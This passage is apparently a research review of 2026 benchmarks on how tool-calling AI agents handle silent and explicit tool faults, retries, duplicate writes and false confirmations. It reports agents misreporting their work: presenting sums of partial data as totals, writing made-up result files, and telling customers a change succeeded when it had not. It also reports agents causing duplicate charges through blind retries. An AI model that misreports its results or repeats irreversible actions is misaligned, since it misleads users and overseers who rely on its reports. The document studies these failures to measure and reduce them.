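DeepSeek's success rate on level 1 was 5%, partly because of its instructions. The right response at that level is to stop, but the standard prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the task. With the warning prompt, which tells the agent to stop and report if no approach works, DeepSeek scored 39%.

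Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found a similar difference on 24 of BFCL's multi-turn tasks. Each run had at most one fault, placed at a chosen point, and a language model judged whether the agent treated the tool's reply as a problem. Agents treated the reply as a problem for 91.3% of explicit faults and 58.8% of silent ones. They did the same in 26.8% of runs without a fault, so the 58.8% overstates how often they detected silent faults.

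In these runs, a missed silent fault often did little damage. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and silent faults didn't clearly lower this rate. Kraishan changed the tool's reply but left the environment intact, so an agent could overlook a wrong number and still take the right actions. ToolMaze corrupts values that later steps need, so a missed fault is much more likely to make the task fail.

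### Whether larger models recover better

Zhu and colleagues also claim that recovery improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than success without faults does. They fitted lines to the scores of six open-weight models. For every tenfold increase in size, success without faults rose by 17.85 points and the recovery rate by 4.88 points, a ratio of 3.66.

The 3.66 is weak evidence about size itself, because the six models come from four developers and size isn't the only difference between them. Qwen3.5 allows a cleaner comparison because the test included versions with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. With the standard prompt, the two versions scored almost the same despite the more than tenfold difference in size. Their success rates without faults were 41.5% and 42.0%, and their average recovery rates were 29.5% and 29.6%. With the warning prompt, the larger version led by 6.5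 points in ordinary success and about 3 points in recovery, a ratio of roughly two.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) compares two sizes of another model, gpt-oss, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The researchers' software, MCP-Injector, sits between an agent and its MCP servers. To choose a realistic mix of faults, they had a language model classify 57,240 discussions from 1,774 MCP projects. About a quarter of the discussions described failures. In the resulting mix, 71% of faults are explicit errors, 19% are silent errors in the content, and the rest are delays or calls that never return. Permanent faults make up 91% of the mix, probably because bug reports underrepresent temporary ones.

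Across 1,350 runs, a third of them with faults, the average task score was 8.08 out of 10 without faults and 3.23 with them. The larger model kept no larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one (p = 0.96), although the margin of error is wide enough to hide a moderate advantage. The two models also scored about the same without faults (8.37 and 8.13), so this comparison, like the one with Qwen, can't show that recovery lags behind ordinary skill. It does suggest that developers shouldn't count on a larger version of the same model to cope better with faults.

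The software around the model may matter more. Iannillo and colleagues used three agent frameworks, and faults lowered the scores of agents built with LangChain by nearly a point less than those of agents built with either of the others. They treat this as suggestive, partly because LangChain agents encountered only 2.3 faults per run, compared with 8.6 in one of the other frameworks. Excluding runs that encountered no fault increases the fall in the average score from 60% to 67%, so a recovery rate should count only runs that encountered the fault.

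### What warnings change

Zhu and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor prompting solves recovery, but their table contradicts the claim about prompting. Under temporary silent faults, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 6.75% to 43.25%. Gemini scored 71.25% without faults, so the warning recovered more than half of the loss. Under temporary explicit faults, it brought Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost back to its fault-free score.

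These models could evidently detect many of the faults but didn't check for them unprompted. The warning didn't fully solve the problem, since Gemini still scored 28 points below its fault-free rate and MiniMax M2.7 hardly benefited. The warning also includes an instruction to check whether values make sense, a statement that different combinations of tools may work, and permission to stop.

Kraishan tried a single line asking the agent to check each result, but it didn't improve detection. This may be because the silent faults were harder to see, since a typical one changed a number by 20% to 60%, which can leave it plausible. The test also covered only two versions of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

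A more targeted warning appears only when a result looks wrong. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) wrote a program that learns rules, such as that a price is always positive, from fault-free runs of other tasks. If a result breaks a rule, the program attaches a notice naming the rule and listing tools the agent could use to recover. On 80 ToolMaze tasks from levels 3 and 4 with silent faults, four models completed 35 of 320 runs without the notices and 90 of 320 with them. Both sets of runs already included ToolMaze's warning prompt, so the notices helped beyond what a general warning did.

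The list of tools made the notice useful. When Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list but kept the rest of the notice, agents did no better than with no notice. Restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points, even though the agents had access to those tools all along. This weakens the conclusion from ToolBench-X that diagnosis is the main bottleneck.

On tasks without faults, the program's false alarms coincided with five new successes and five new failures out of 114 runs. When the researchers injected faults modeled on real incidents, the program caught only about 46% of them, and task completion didn't improve.

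Some silent faults leave no trace in the reply. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) studies services that ignore part of a request. For example, an agent asks how many samples meet two conditions, and the service applies only one and returns too high a number. The harness can detect this with extra queries, because the number of samples that meet a condition plus the number that don't must equal the total when the condition is left out.

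The team then compared ways of acting on a failed check, using seven open models:

| What the harness does | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% |
| Warns the agent and allows the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withholds the suspect number | 1.7% |

A warning alone hardly helped, because agents usually noticed it and gave the number anyway. Allowing agents to give no number greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but their share still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Withholding the number worked for every model, but Dip and colleagues note that their method prevents wrong answers mainly through refusals to answer. Under ToolMaze's rules, refusing is right only if no other route is left.

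## Faults in real files, databases, shells and local web servers: RetryRealistic

RetryRealistic, from November 2026, has agents work with files on a real disk, SQLite databases, a command shell and a small web server on the tester's own computer, whereas ToolMaze answers every call from fixed tables. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) used RetryRealistic to test whether agents that run into a broken tool admit the failure or give the user a wrong answer.

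### Tools, tasks and retry rules

Four of the eight tools read a file, write a file, list a folder and check whether a file exists. The other four run shell commands, query a database, send web requests and do arithmetic. The shell accepts only 24 commands, such as cat, grep, sort and python3, and the web server returns prepared responses. There are no build tools, but one task can combine files, network calls and data parsing.

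The minimum number of calls ranges from two to seven across the 30 tasks. Every task has a known correct answer, and Kaynar and colleagues designed a second route to it in case the first fails. For example, the same sales figures might be in both a file and a database.

A planned fault has a target, which is a tool and sometimes a piece of text in the arguments, such as a file name. The first call that matches the target fails. The type of fault determines what a retry does:

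| Fault | Effect of repeating the call |
|---|---|
| Timeout, network error, locked database | Succeeds half the time |
| Denied permission, missing file, rejected login, failed command | Fails every time |
| Malformed output | Returns the same damaged output |
| Partial data | Returns incomplete data again |

An agent that retries a timeout up to three times has a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of succeeding. For the faults in the last three rows, the agent has to use another tool, find the data elsewhere or report the problem.

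### Half the rows, reported as a total

In one run, the agent had to find a company's total revenue, which was $48,750. The call that read the data returned only half the rows and no error. The agent added them up and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00".

The agent did the arithmetic correctly for the rows it had, but it had no evidence that these were all the rows. It could have checked by counting the rows with a different tool. A user who sees only the final message has no reason to doubt the answer.

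Kaynar and colleagues count this answer as fabricated because they apply that label to any answer that asserts a wrong or unsupported value. The label therefore covers correct sums of incomplete data as well as invented numbers. Their honest failure category is also broad, since it includes runs that ended without any answer.

### Results by agent and by fault

Four agents made 2,100 runs with planned faults. The figures are percentages of runs.

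| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6 | 5.5 | 26.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 19.0 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9 | 25.9 | 55.2 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was right almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, a difference that success rates alone would not show.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
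|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Malformed output | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Denied permission | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Timeout | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Network error | 58.3 | 13.9 | 27.8 |
| Rejected login | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| Failed command | 55.6 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| Missing file | 58.6 | 11.1 | 30.3 |
| Locked database | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault affects fabrication more than the choice of model does. Fault type explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and model choice explains 3.8%, so most of the variation comes from something else. A different set of four models could also reverse the order. The high fabrication rate for partial data is better supported, because every agent fabricated most often under that fault.

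The biggest gap in these results is that RetryRealistic doesn't report how many of its 360 runs without faults succeeded, so there is no baseline. Llama-3.1-8B may have failed many tasks simply because they were too hard for it. Six of the nine faults have success rates between 55% and 60%, whether or not a retry can work, and the agents may have scored about the same without any faults.

### Accepting bad data at first contact

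Kaynar and colleagues attribute fabrication to what they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts damaged data as soon as it arrives and builds an answer on it. The alternative explanation is that agents retry repeatedly, get confused and eventually make something up. On permanent faults, agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs when they repeated a visibly failing call at most once, and in 7.0% when they repeated it three or more times.

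This comparison is weaker than it looks because partial data never produces a visible failure, so runs with partial data mostly end up in the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. The team therefore also counted how often agents repeated the damaged call. In 554 of 609 runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. Since the rest did not, an agent that moves on hasn't necessarily accepted the damaged data. It may have noticed the damage and switched tools, which is the better response when a repeat returns the same damage.

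A further experiment gives much better evidence. It kept the tasks, the target and the retry rule the same and changed only what the faulty call returned:

| Content of the faulty reply | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Message that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

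The clear message hardly changed how often agents failed honestly. It mainly replaced wrong answers with right ones, probably because it made agents look for the second route. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with the clear message. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was only four percentage points.

Agents fabricated more often when they couldn't reason before acting (25.6% of runs instead of 17.3%), though they gave as many correct answers. An instruction never to invent values lowered the rate to 13.7%, but it didn't help with partial data, since an agent has to notice that data is missing before it can report it.

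The team also added a monitor that uses a stronger model to detect errors and code to check whether the values in the answer appear in the tools' output or follow from it. Fabrication fell to 10.8% overall, but only to 32.1% with partial data. The $32,000 would pass such a check because it is the sum of the rows the agent received.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper contrast between announced and unannounced failures. They made Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool that always returned an unusable reply, and counted an answer as dishonest if it asserted a value or gave a false reason for withholding one. None of the answers was dishonest when the reply was marked as an error, but 45.3% were when it was marked as a success and contained "[REDACTED]" instead of the value.

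In Sethi and colleagues' test, truncated replies led to dishonest answers in only 3.5% of cases, which seems to contradict RetryRealistic. The results differ because their truncation removed the requested value, whereas an agent can still compute a plausible total from half a table.

Requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. However, every reply in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would get a perfect score. The test can't show whether the requirement makes a model reject good data.

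Bad data does less harm if it doesn't persist. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* describes an experiment in which one important tool result was corrupted in each of a set of successful question-answering runs, while all later calls returned correct data. In 87.5% of the runs that were judged, the agent still reached the correct answer, usually without mentioning the contradiction. RetryRealistic damages partial data again each time the call is repeated, so agents don't get a correction unless they look elsewhere.

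### How much of RetryRealistic is real

Only three of RetryRealistic's nine faults can come from an operating system or a running server, although Kaynar and colleagues argue that a simulation can't faithfully reproduce the permission errors and error codes these produce. The operating system denies permission, and the local web server returns network errors and rejects logins. For the other six, code between the agent and the tool writes the error that the real component would give, such as SQLite's "database is locked". The web server is also a mock, although requests to it travel over a real connection.

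In a real file system, a locked file is locked for every tool. A planned "not found" error, however, affects only calls that match its target, so the file is still on the disk and the agent can presumably open it with cat. This may explain why agents succeeded in 58.6% of runs with a missing file but only 6.6% with denied permission. Even DeepSeek-V4 succeeded in only 9.7% of the denied-permission runs, which suggests that the designed second route is often of little use when the operating system blocks the data itself.

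RetryRealistic normally stops agents from changing permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues allowed it, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on these tasks rose to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from zero to 4.2%. BFCL can't test whether agents can change permissions, because its in-memory file system has none. RetryRealistic counts unlocking a file as a success, but on a real computer somebody may have locked it on purpose.

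Some planned faults had no effect. In 118 of the 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call that was supposed to fail. ToolMaze avoids most such cases by attaching the fault to a step instead of a particular tool. In another 84 runs, the partial-data fault changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. Kaynar and colleagues kept all these runs in their results, which makes partial data look less dangerous than it is. The 38.3% fabrication rate represents 124 of 324 runs, but only 223 of those runs contained damaged data. If all the fabrications occurred in those 223 runs, the rate among them was 56%.

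*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) runs an agent with its real tools, records the responses, then replays the task with one response changed. If the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording, the real tool answers it. In one scenario, the user asks for India's current population and the changed response contains the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three of five agents presented this figure as current, although the response included the year.

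Across the five agents, the pass rate was 92% for failures such as timeouts and denied permission, but 48% for stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and treat this result as a hypothesis. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, but its score on stale data fell from 4 to 3.

Little direct evidence shows whether real tools change how often agents fabricate. In a pilot reported in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026), four OpenAI models fabricated in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. But Gurram counted an answer as fabricated only if the agent gave it confidently without a single successful tool call, so the quality of the tools could hardly have affected the results.

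In Gurram's main experiment, some models wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same message. The harness accepted the answer without running the call, so the result the model reported was a guess. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model got no tool output. A fabrication rate therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

### Grading the answer instead of the behavior

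Kaynar and colleagues first asked language models to sort runs by behavior, such as retry loops, drift from the task or fabrication. On a sample of 216 runs, two judges chose the same category only 67% of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.58. When the same judges compared the final answers with the known correct ones, they agreed on 94% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.91.

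A likely reason is that one run can contain both a retry loop and a fabricated answer, so a judge has to decide which matters more, while comparing $32,000 with $48,750 requires no such decision. Having only three outcomes probably helped too. Kraishan raised the kappa between a human and a model from 0.47 to 0.69 just by merging three categories into two.

Agreement between graders doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Gurram had three people grade 100 runs using task descriptions that didn't contain the answers. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88. A program could check 85 of the runs against the correct tool results, and its grade differed from the human majority's on 18 of them. Based on the correct results, the program was right in 16 of these cases and the humans in none, with two unclear.

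RetryRealistic gives its judge a reference answer, which avoids this problem as long as the answer is right. Gurram found that the stored reference solution contradicted the user's request in 38% of the 945 tasks that could be checked.

### Replayable faults in ToolMisuseBench

*ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) uses simulated tools instead of real software so that runs can be repeated exactly. The benchmark, released in April 2026, covers tools for record-keeping, information retrieval, files and scheduling. It has 6,800 tasks, including 1,000 for the public test.

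Each task includes a written fault plan, which can make a tool fail on its third call, for example, or whenever an argument matches a pattern. A fixed seed controls any random choice, so the same actions always trigger the same faults. The faults are interface changes, rate limits, timeouts, authorization failures and error messages rewritten to be misleading or unclear.

ToolMisuseBench also limits steps, tool calls and retries, and it ends a run that exceeds the retry limit. To reward efficiency, it calculates

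S(k) = tasks solved with at most k tool calls / all tasks

for limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 calls. An agent that needs 20 calls to solve a task gets credit for it only at the highest limit.

Sigdel and Baral tested three scripted programs and no language models. All three solved 25% of the tasks, and a higher call limit made no difference. They solved about half of the tasks with timeouts or changed interfaces, and none of those with rate limits or authorization failures. Without results from a stronger agent, nobody can tell whether the tasks in those last two groups are hard or impossible.

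The results also show that reporting recovery alone can make a small improvement look like a major one. Adding rules for repairing bad calls raised recovery after timeouts from 0% to 50.2%, but success on the same tasks rose only from 49.9% to 50.2%.

### The same error, delivered differently

Fault plans determine what goes wrong, but how the harness reports the failure to the model also affects what the model does. In November 2026, Woo, Conde and Reviriego tested this with 13 open models in *Same Error, Different Recovery*. Normally an error arrives as the tool's reply. They also tried removing the failed call and its reply from the conversation and describing the failure in a note in the user's message. They tested both forms with and without a sentence of advice, for example that the failure is temporary and a retry should work.

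The table shows how often two small models correctly repeated a call after a temporary error and stopped after a permanent one.

| How the error arrives | Qwen3-8B, temporary | Qwen3-8B, permanent | Llama-3.1-8B, temporary | Llama-3.1-8B, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's reply | 0% | 100% | 98% | 2% |
| Tool's reply with advice | 8% | 100% | 98% | 10% |
| Note replacing the failed call | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
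| Note with advice | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

When the tool's reply includes the error, Qwen3-8B almost always gives up and Llama-3.1-8B almost always tries again, whatever the error is. Llama would therefore score far higher on a benchmark with only temporary faults, and Qwen would score far higher on one with only permanent faults.

Keeping the failed call in the conversation and adding the note and advice in a new user message fixed Llama's problem. In a second set of tests, Llama-3.1-8B stopped after 98% of permanent errors when given this format. The format wasn't the best one for every model. Because the advice states what to do, these tests measure whether models follow advice more than whether they can diagnose a fault.

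Woo and colleagues then built software that recognizes errors and adds such notes automatically. On ToolMaze's simplest tasks with explicit faults, it raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. It gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the errors. Agents that received advice based on the exact type of fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher. On Kraishan's tasks, the notes had no measurable effect.

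The clearest change came in a small test with a coding agent. The agent had to download data, but the server refused access, so any result file it wrote had to be made up. Without the notes, the agent reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a result file in 5. With the notes, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a result file.

The notes put text from a tool into a user message, where a malicious instruction may have more authority. Advice to retry can also lead an agent to repeat an action that had already worked, such as a payment. Woo and colleagues didn't measure such side effects and recommend limiting retry advice to calls that are safe to repeat.

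## Writes with a lost or false confirmation: UndoBench and SSCBench

Suppose an agent renews a customer's subscription for $1,200. The payment service charges the card, but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the agent. The agent gets a timeout, just as it would if the request had never arrived. If it sends the request again, the customer pays $2,400.

An idempotency key prevents the second charge. It is a label, such as "renewal-99-october", that the agent or its software attaches to the request. The server stores the key with the result, and if another request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored result without charging the card again. This works only if the server supports keys and the retry uses the same one.

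If the customer has already paid twice, the agent can refund the second charge. The refund is a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets an earlier one. It restores the balance, but the second charge may have overdrawn the customer's account in the meantime.

### The same workflow with and without a fault

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, October 2026) tests how well agents recover from such faults. It has 36 workflows in eight domains: cloud services, customer records, databases, Git, messaging, payments, storage and support tickets. The services are stand-ins, such as SQLite databases, local Git projects and mock payment systems.

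The harness runs each workflow twice from the same seed, once normally and once with a single fault. The fault can occur before the service makes a change, halfway through the change, or after the change but before the confirmation arrives. If an agent fails the normal run, its failure in the faulted run isn't evidence about recovery.

UndoBench checks the outcome in two ways. One program inspects the final state, for example whether the subscription is active. Another goes through a log of every change the services made and counts

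duplicates = sum over targets of max(0, changes − 1)

where a target is something the task should change once. If an agent charges a card twice and then refunds one payment, the final balance is correct but the log contains both charges. The log also reveals missing effects, such as a charge that never happened because the agent gave up.

The main study used 12 workflows that Sah and colleagues had held back for testing. It produced 2,880 pairs of runs, each with one normal run and one in which the confirmation was lost after the change. The agent succeeded in 2,406 of the normal runs, and in 1,124 of those pairs it also succeeded in the run with the fault.

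success without a fault = 2,406 / 2,880 = 83.54%

success with a fault = 1,124 / 2,880 = 39.03%

conditional recovery = 1,124 / 2,406 = 46.72%

The 39.03% combines failures to recover with failures on tasks the agent couldn't do even in a normal run. Conditional recovery excludes those tasks. ToolMaze uses a different denominator for its recovery rate, the number of runs that encountered the fault. The agents failed all 240 normal runs of one UndoBench workflow, which swaps stored files, so that workflow has no conditional recovery rate.

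### Why keys helped in only a few workflows

Sah and colleagues compared three ways of dealing with an error:

| Method | Conditional recovery | Runs with a duplicate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simple retry, up to three times | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| A key on every call that changes something | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| A local journal of the agent's calls | 43.89% | 51.67% |

The journal hardly helped because it recorded only what the agent had sent. It couldn't show whether the server had made the change, so the usual fallback was to retry.

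Keys failed in many runs because only three of the 12 services recognized them. In three other workflows, a repeat did no harm. The database rejected a second copy of the migration, Git blocked a duplicate release tag, and a repeated traffic switch set the same value again. The remaining six services ignored the key, and retrying caused a duplicate in all 400 runs across five of their workflows and in 36 of 80 runs of the sixth. These duplicates account for the whole 45.42%.

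With keys, the number of runs with duplicates fell from 512 to 436. The difference of 76 equals the number of duplicates that simple retry had caused in two payment workflows. Keys therefore prevented all the duplicates in those two workflows and none elsewhere, so the average gain depends mainly on how many of the chosen services support keys.

This is also why the 10.72-point gain in conditional recovery has such a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0 to 24.23 points. Sah and colleagues ran each workflow with 20 seeds, but repeating a workflow doesn't add a new kind of service to the sample. The overall figure of 46.72% has the same weakness. Five workflows had a recovery rate of 0% with both simple retry and keys, while three had 100%, so a different selection of workflows could give a very different average.

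### Newer models, and faults at other moments

The main study used Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, two small models much less capable than current agents. Sah and colleagues later repeated it with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, which succeeded in about 79% of normal runs. With simple retry, conditional recovery was only 21.08% for Gemini and 21.89% for GLM, again with wide intervals (2.73% to 43.87% and 0% to 50%). Duplicates occurred in 65.62% of Gemini's runs and 51.25% of GLM's.

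When the team added key support to all 12 services, the two newer models recovered in 741 of 762 pairs (97.24%) and caused no duplicates. In 17 of the 21 failures, the request to the model failed before the model called any tool. In the other four, the server correctly ignored the repeated request, but the model then produced an unusable tool call.

Another experiment introduced the fault at other moments. The table shows the newer models' conditional recovery on four multi-step workflows, and includes a method that retries only after checking whether the change happened.

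| Method | Before the change | During the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
| Keys | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Check, then retry | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

Retrying is safe if nothing has happened yet. Half-finished changes are much harder to handle, because a key can identify a repeated request but can't complete or clean up a partial result. Checking first helped with half-finished changes only in the cloud workflow, where the check showed that the new service was already running, so the agent could switch the traffic over. In the Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked the next command. In a storage workflow, the check couldn't detect the unfinished upload.

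If a test loses the confirmation only after a successful change, an agent can score well by never retrying, because it will cause no duplicates. In one set of UndoBench runs, the check-then-retry method had no way to check seven of the 12 workflows, so it didn't retry and scored 100% on all seven. If the request had been lost instead, not retrying would have left the customer without a renewal.

### When checking first is not enough

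*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) closes this loophole with LIMBO, a benchmark of six simulated services. LIMBO gives the agent the same timeout whether or not the service carried out the request. Li tested nine models and let them decide whether to retry, check, wait or ask a human operator.

In LIMBO, the six strongest models nearly always checked whether a write had gone through before retrying, and they created duplicates in only 0.5% of runs with a lost confirmation. UndoBench reports much higher duplicate rates, but its simple retry repeats a call after any error, whereas LIMBO's agents could check first and were told to do everything exactly once. When Li added software that retried automatically, in a test with four of the models and eight of LIMBO's twelve kinds of fault, the duplicate rate rose to about 50%. UndoBench's results are therefore good evidence against automatic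 retries, but weak evidence about how well current models decide whether to retry.

The strong models did much worse when the request was still on its way. The agent checked, found no sign of the request and sent it again. Both requests then took effect, which produced duplicates in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice and returned a normal success message, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs, since the agent had no reason to suspect a problem.

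Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of delayed requests. An agent that always completes the task when its request has been lost must resend the request at some point, say after five minutes. If the original is only delayed and takes effect after ten minutes, the agent has seen the same evidence by minute five as it would if the request had been lost, so it resends the request and causes a duplicate. Waiting longer works only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking succeeded in 99% of runs, but with delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour raised success only to 84%.

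The strong models were safer when they couldn't look up a write afterward. They duplicated 13% of these writes, compared with 28% to 31% of writes that they could look up but that had no protection against repeats. They usually asked the operator, who knew what had happened, when they had no way to check, but when they could check, they trusted a result that could be out of date.

Adding key support to every write cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs, and none of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or made up a new key for the retry.

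### Success reported, but nothing written

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), also from October, gives the agent a false confirmation. It builds on the original τ-bench, which has a retail database of customers, orders and products and an airline database of customers, flights and reservations. The agent reads and changes these records through tools while a language model plays the customer.

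In one kind of task, a customer asks to change flights. The update tool returns "status: success", but the reservation stays the same. If the agent then tells the customer that the flight has changed, it has relied on a false report that it could have caught by reading the reservation again.

He and colleagues argue that a test can't count this as ignoring contrary evidence unless the agent had such evidence before it relied on the report. They therefore accept a case only if they can show a sequence of permitted calls that would reveal the truth in time. The evidence must come from a reliable source that the fault hasn't altered, concern the same record and request, and be enough to contradict the false report. They also run a faulted task only if the agent has first solved it without the fault, much as UndoBench does with its pairs.

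Even when a case passes this test, an agent may not look. For each run, He and colleagues recorded when the agent saw the unchanged reservation and when it first relied on the claimed change. The table covers 141 runs with the false confirmation across five models. The totals in the middle column are calculated from published percentages.

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Relied on the false report |
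|---|---|---|
| Before using the result | 57 | 17 |
| After using the result | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents relied on the false report in 101 runs. In 44 of these they eventually saw the contradicting evidence, but they saw it in time in only 17. In the remaining 84 of the 101 runs, the agents did not ignore evidence, but they made the mistake of not checking before telling the customer, when they could have. The remedy for those runs is to make agents check rather than to make them better at weighing evidence.

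The difference shows up between models too:

| Model | Saw it in time | Saw it too late | Never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |

GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro both relied on the false report in every run. Terra usually read the reservation after telling the customer, while V4 Pro never read it again. Luna always checked in time and relied on the false report only once. DeepSeek Flash checked in time in 25 runs but still relied on the false report in 13 or 14 of them, so it often failed to use the evidence it had.

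Whether agents check also depends on the interface. In a paired experiment with four of the models, He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation again. Without the cue, agents reread it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and never saw the evidence in time. They relied on the false report in all 115 runs, up from 76.

Three other SSCBench faults corrupt a value the agent reads. One moves a return flight to a date that conflicts with the outbound flight in the same reply. Agents relied on the wrong date in all 149 runs, although they always had the contradicting evidence in time, so an agent may see both values and still not compare them. Another fault changes the payment type, and agents relied on the wrong type in 89 of 150 runs.

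He and colleagues distinguish three kinds of success. Prevention means the agent sees the evidence and avoids the error, revision means it later stops endorsing the error, and repair means it fixes the effects. Of the 27 agents that saw the unchanged reservation too late, 26 no longer endorsed the false report at the end. That counts as revision, but SSCBench didn't test whether anyone then got the right flight. Of the 17 that saw the evidence in time but made the error anyway, 14 still endorsed it at the end.

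It is hard to detect automatically when an agent first relies on an error. He and colleagues compared several automated methods with human judgments, and the best of those tested on all four faults found the exact step in only 51% of cases. SSCBench's own measurements agreed with the human judgments much more often, but they use a detailed description of each fault that a general-purpose judge doesn't have.

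SSCBench's results aren't directly comparable with those from later versions of τ-bench. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that 29 of the 50 airline tasks changed substantially between τ²-bench and τ³-bench, which came out in March 2026. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), that release also added statements graded by a language model to the scoring of 40 retail tasks. Anyone reporting a score therefore needs to name the release as well as the benchmark.

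### Whether preventing duplicates is enough

Idempotency keys stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, but someone still has to find out whether the original request worked. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, November 2026) tested this in software that carries out an agent's actions. The study replayed 96 saved model responses instead of running live agents, so its results concern the software around a model, not the model's decisions.

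The full system has a ledger, which records each action before sending it and again when it is complete. It also uses keys and reconciliation, which means asking the target service after a crash what actually happened. Xu interrupted the system at chosen points and compared it with versions that lacked some of these parts:

| Version | Repeated effects | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 of 200 runs | Recovered in all 300 recovery tests |
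| Simpler versions without ledger or keys | 117 of 200 | No way to recover after a crash |
| No reconciliation | 0 of 200 | Outcome unknown in all 100 crashes after a change |
| No ledger | 0 of 300 | Recovered in 200 of 300 recovery tests |

Without reconciliation, the system never updated a support ticket twice, but after a crash it couldn't tell whether it had updated the ticket at all. Without the ledger, none of the 170 completed changes that Xu checked had a record of completion. A benchmark that counts only duplicates would give all three versions with keys the same perfect score.

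However, the unknown outcomes depend partly on Xu's design. When the system finds an unfinished action in the ledger, it reports the outcome as ambiguous instead of resending the request. Li proves that resending the request with the same key until an answer arrives is enough if the server returns the original result for a repeated key. UndoBench's 97.24% recovery rate with keys on every service supports this. Preventing duplicates isn't enough by itself, but a key can also help the agent find out what happened if the system resends the request with it.

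The system has to store the key or be able to recompute it after a crash. UndoBench derives it from the task and the call's arguments, so a restarted agent gets the same key. But two intentional payments of $50 to the same person within one task would also have the same key, so the server would treat the second as a retry and not make it.

Xu's safeguards also have drawbacks. The full system handled about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. It does not mark an action as complete until it has saved the evidence, so when Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

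### What a test of state recovery must record

| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The same run without a fault | Whether the agent could do the task at all |
| What the service did, and when | Whether a retry was necessary or harmful |
| Every effect, including reversed ones | Duplicate charges that a refund would hide |
| The final state | Missing, partial and unwanted changes |
| What the agent read, and when | Whether it checked before relying on a result |
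| The agent's final claim | Whether the user would learn of a problem |

Whether an agent reads the required files matters even when the final state is correct. Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, injected faults into work on a real GitLab installation, where agents had to read files, create one issue, write a report and verify the result. Of 1,879 runs with known outcomes, 318 ended in the correct state but failed the full requirements, and in 311 of these the agent had skipped required reading. The prompt supplied the text of the issue and the report, so an agent could produce the right result without reading the files.

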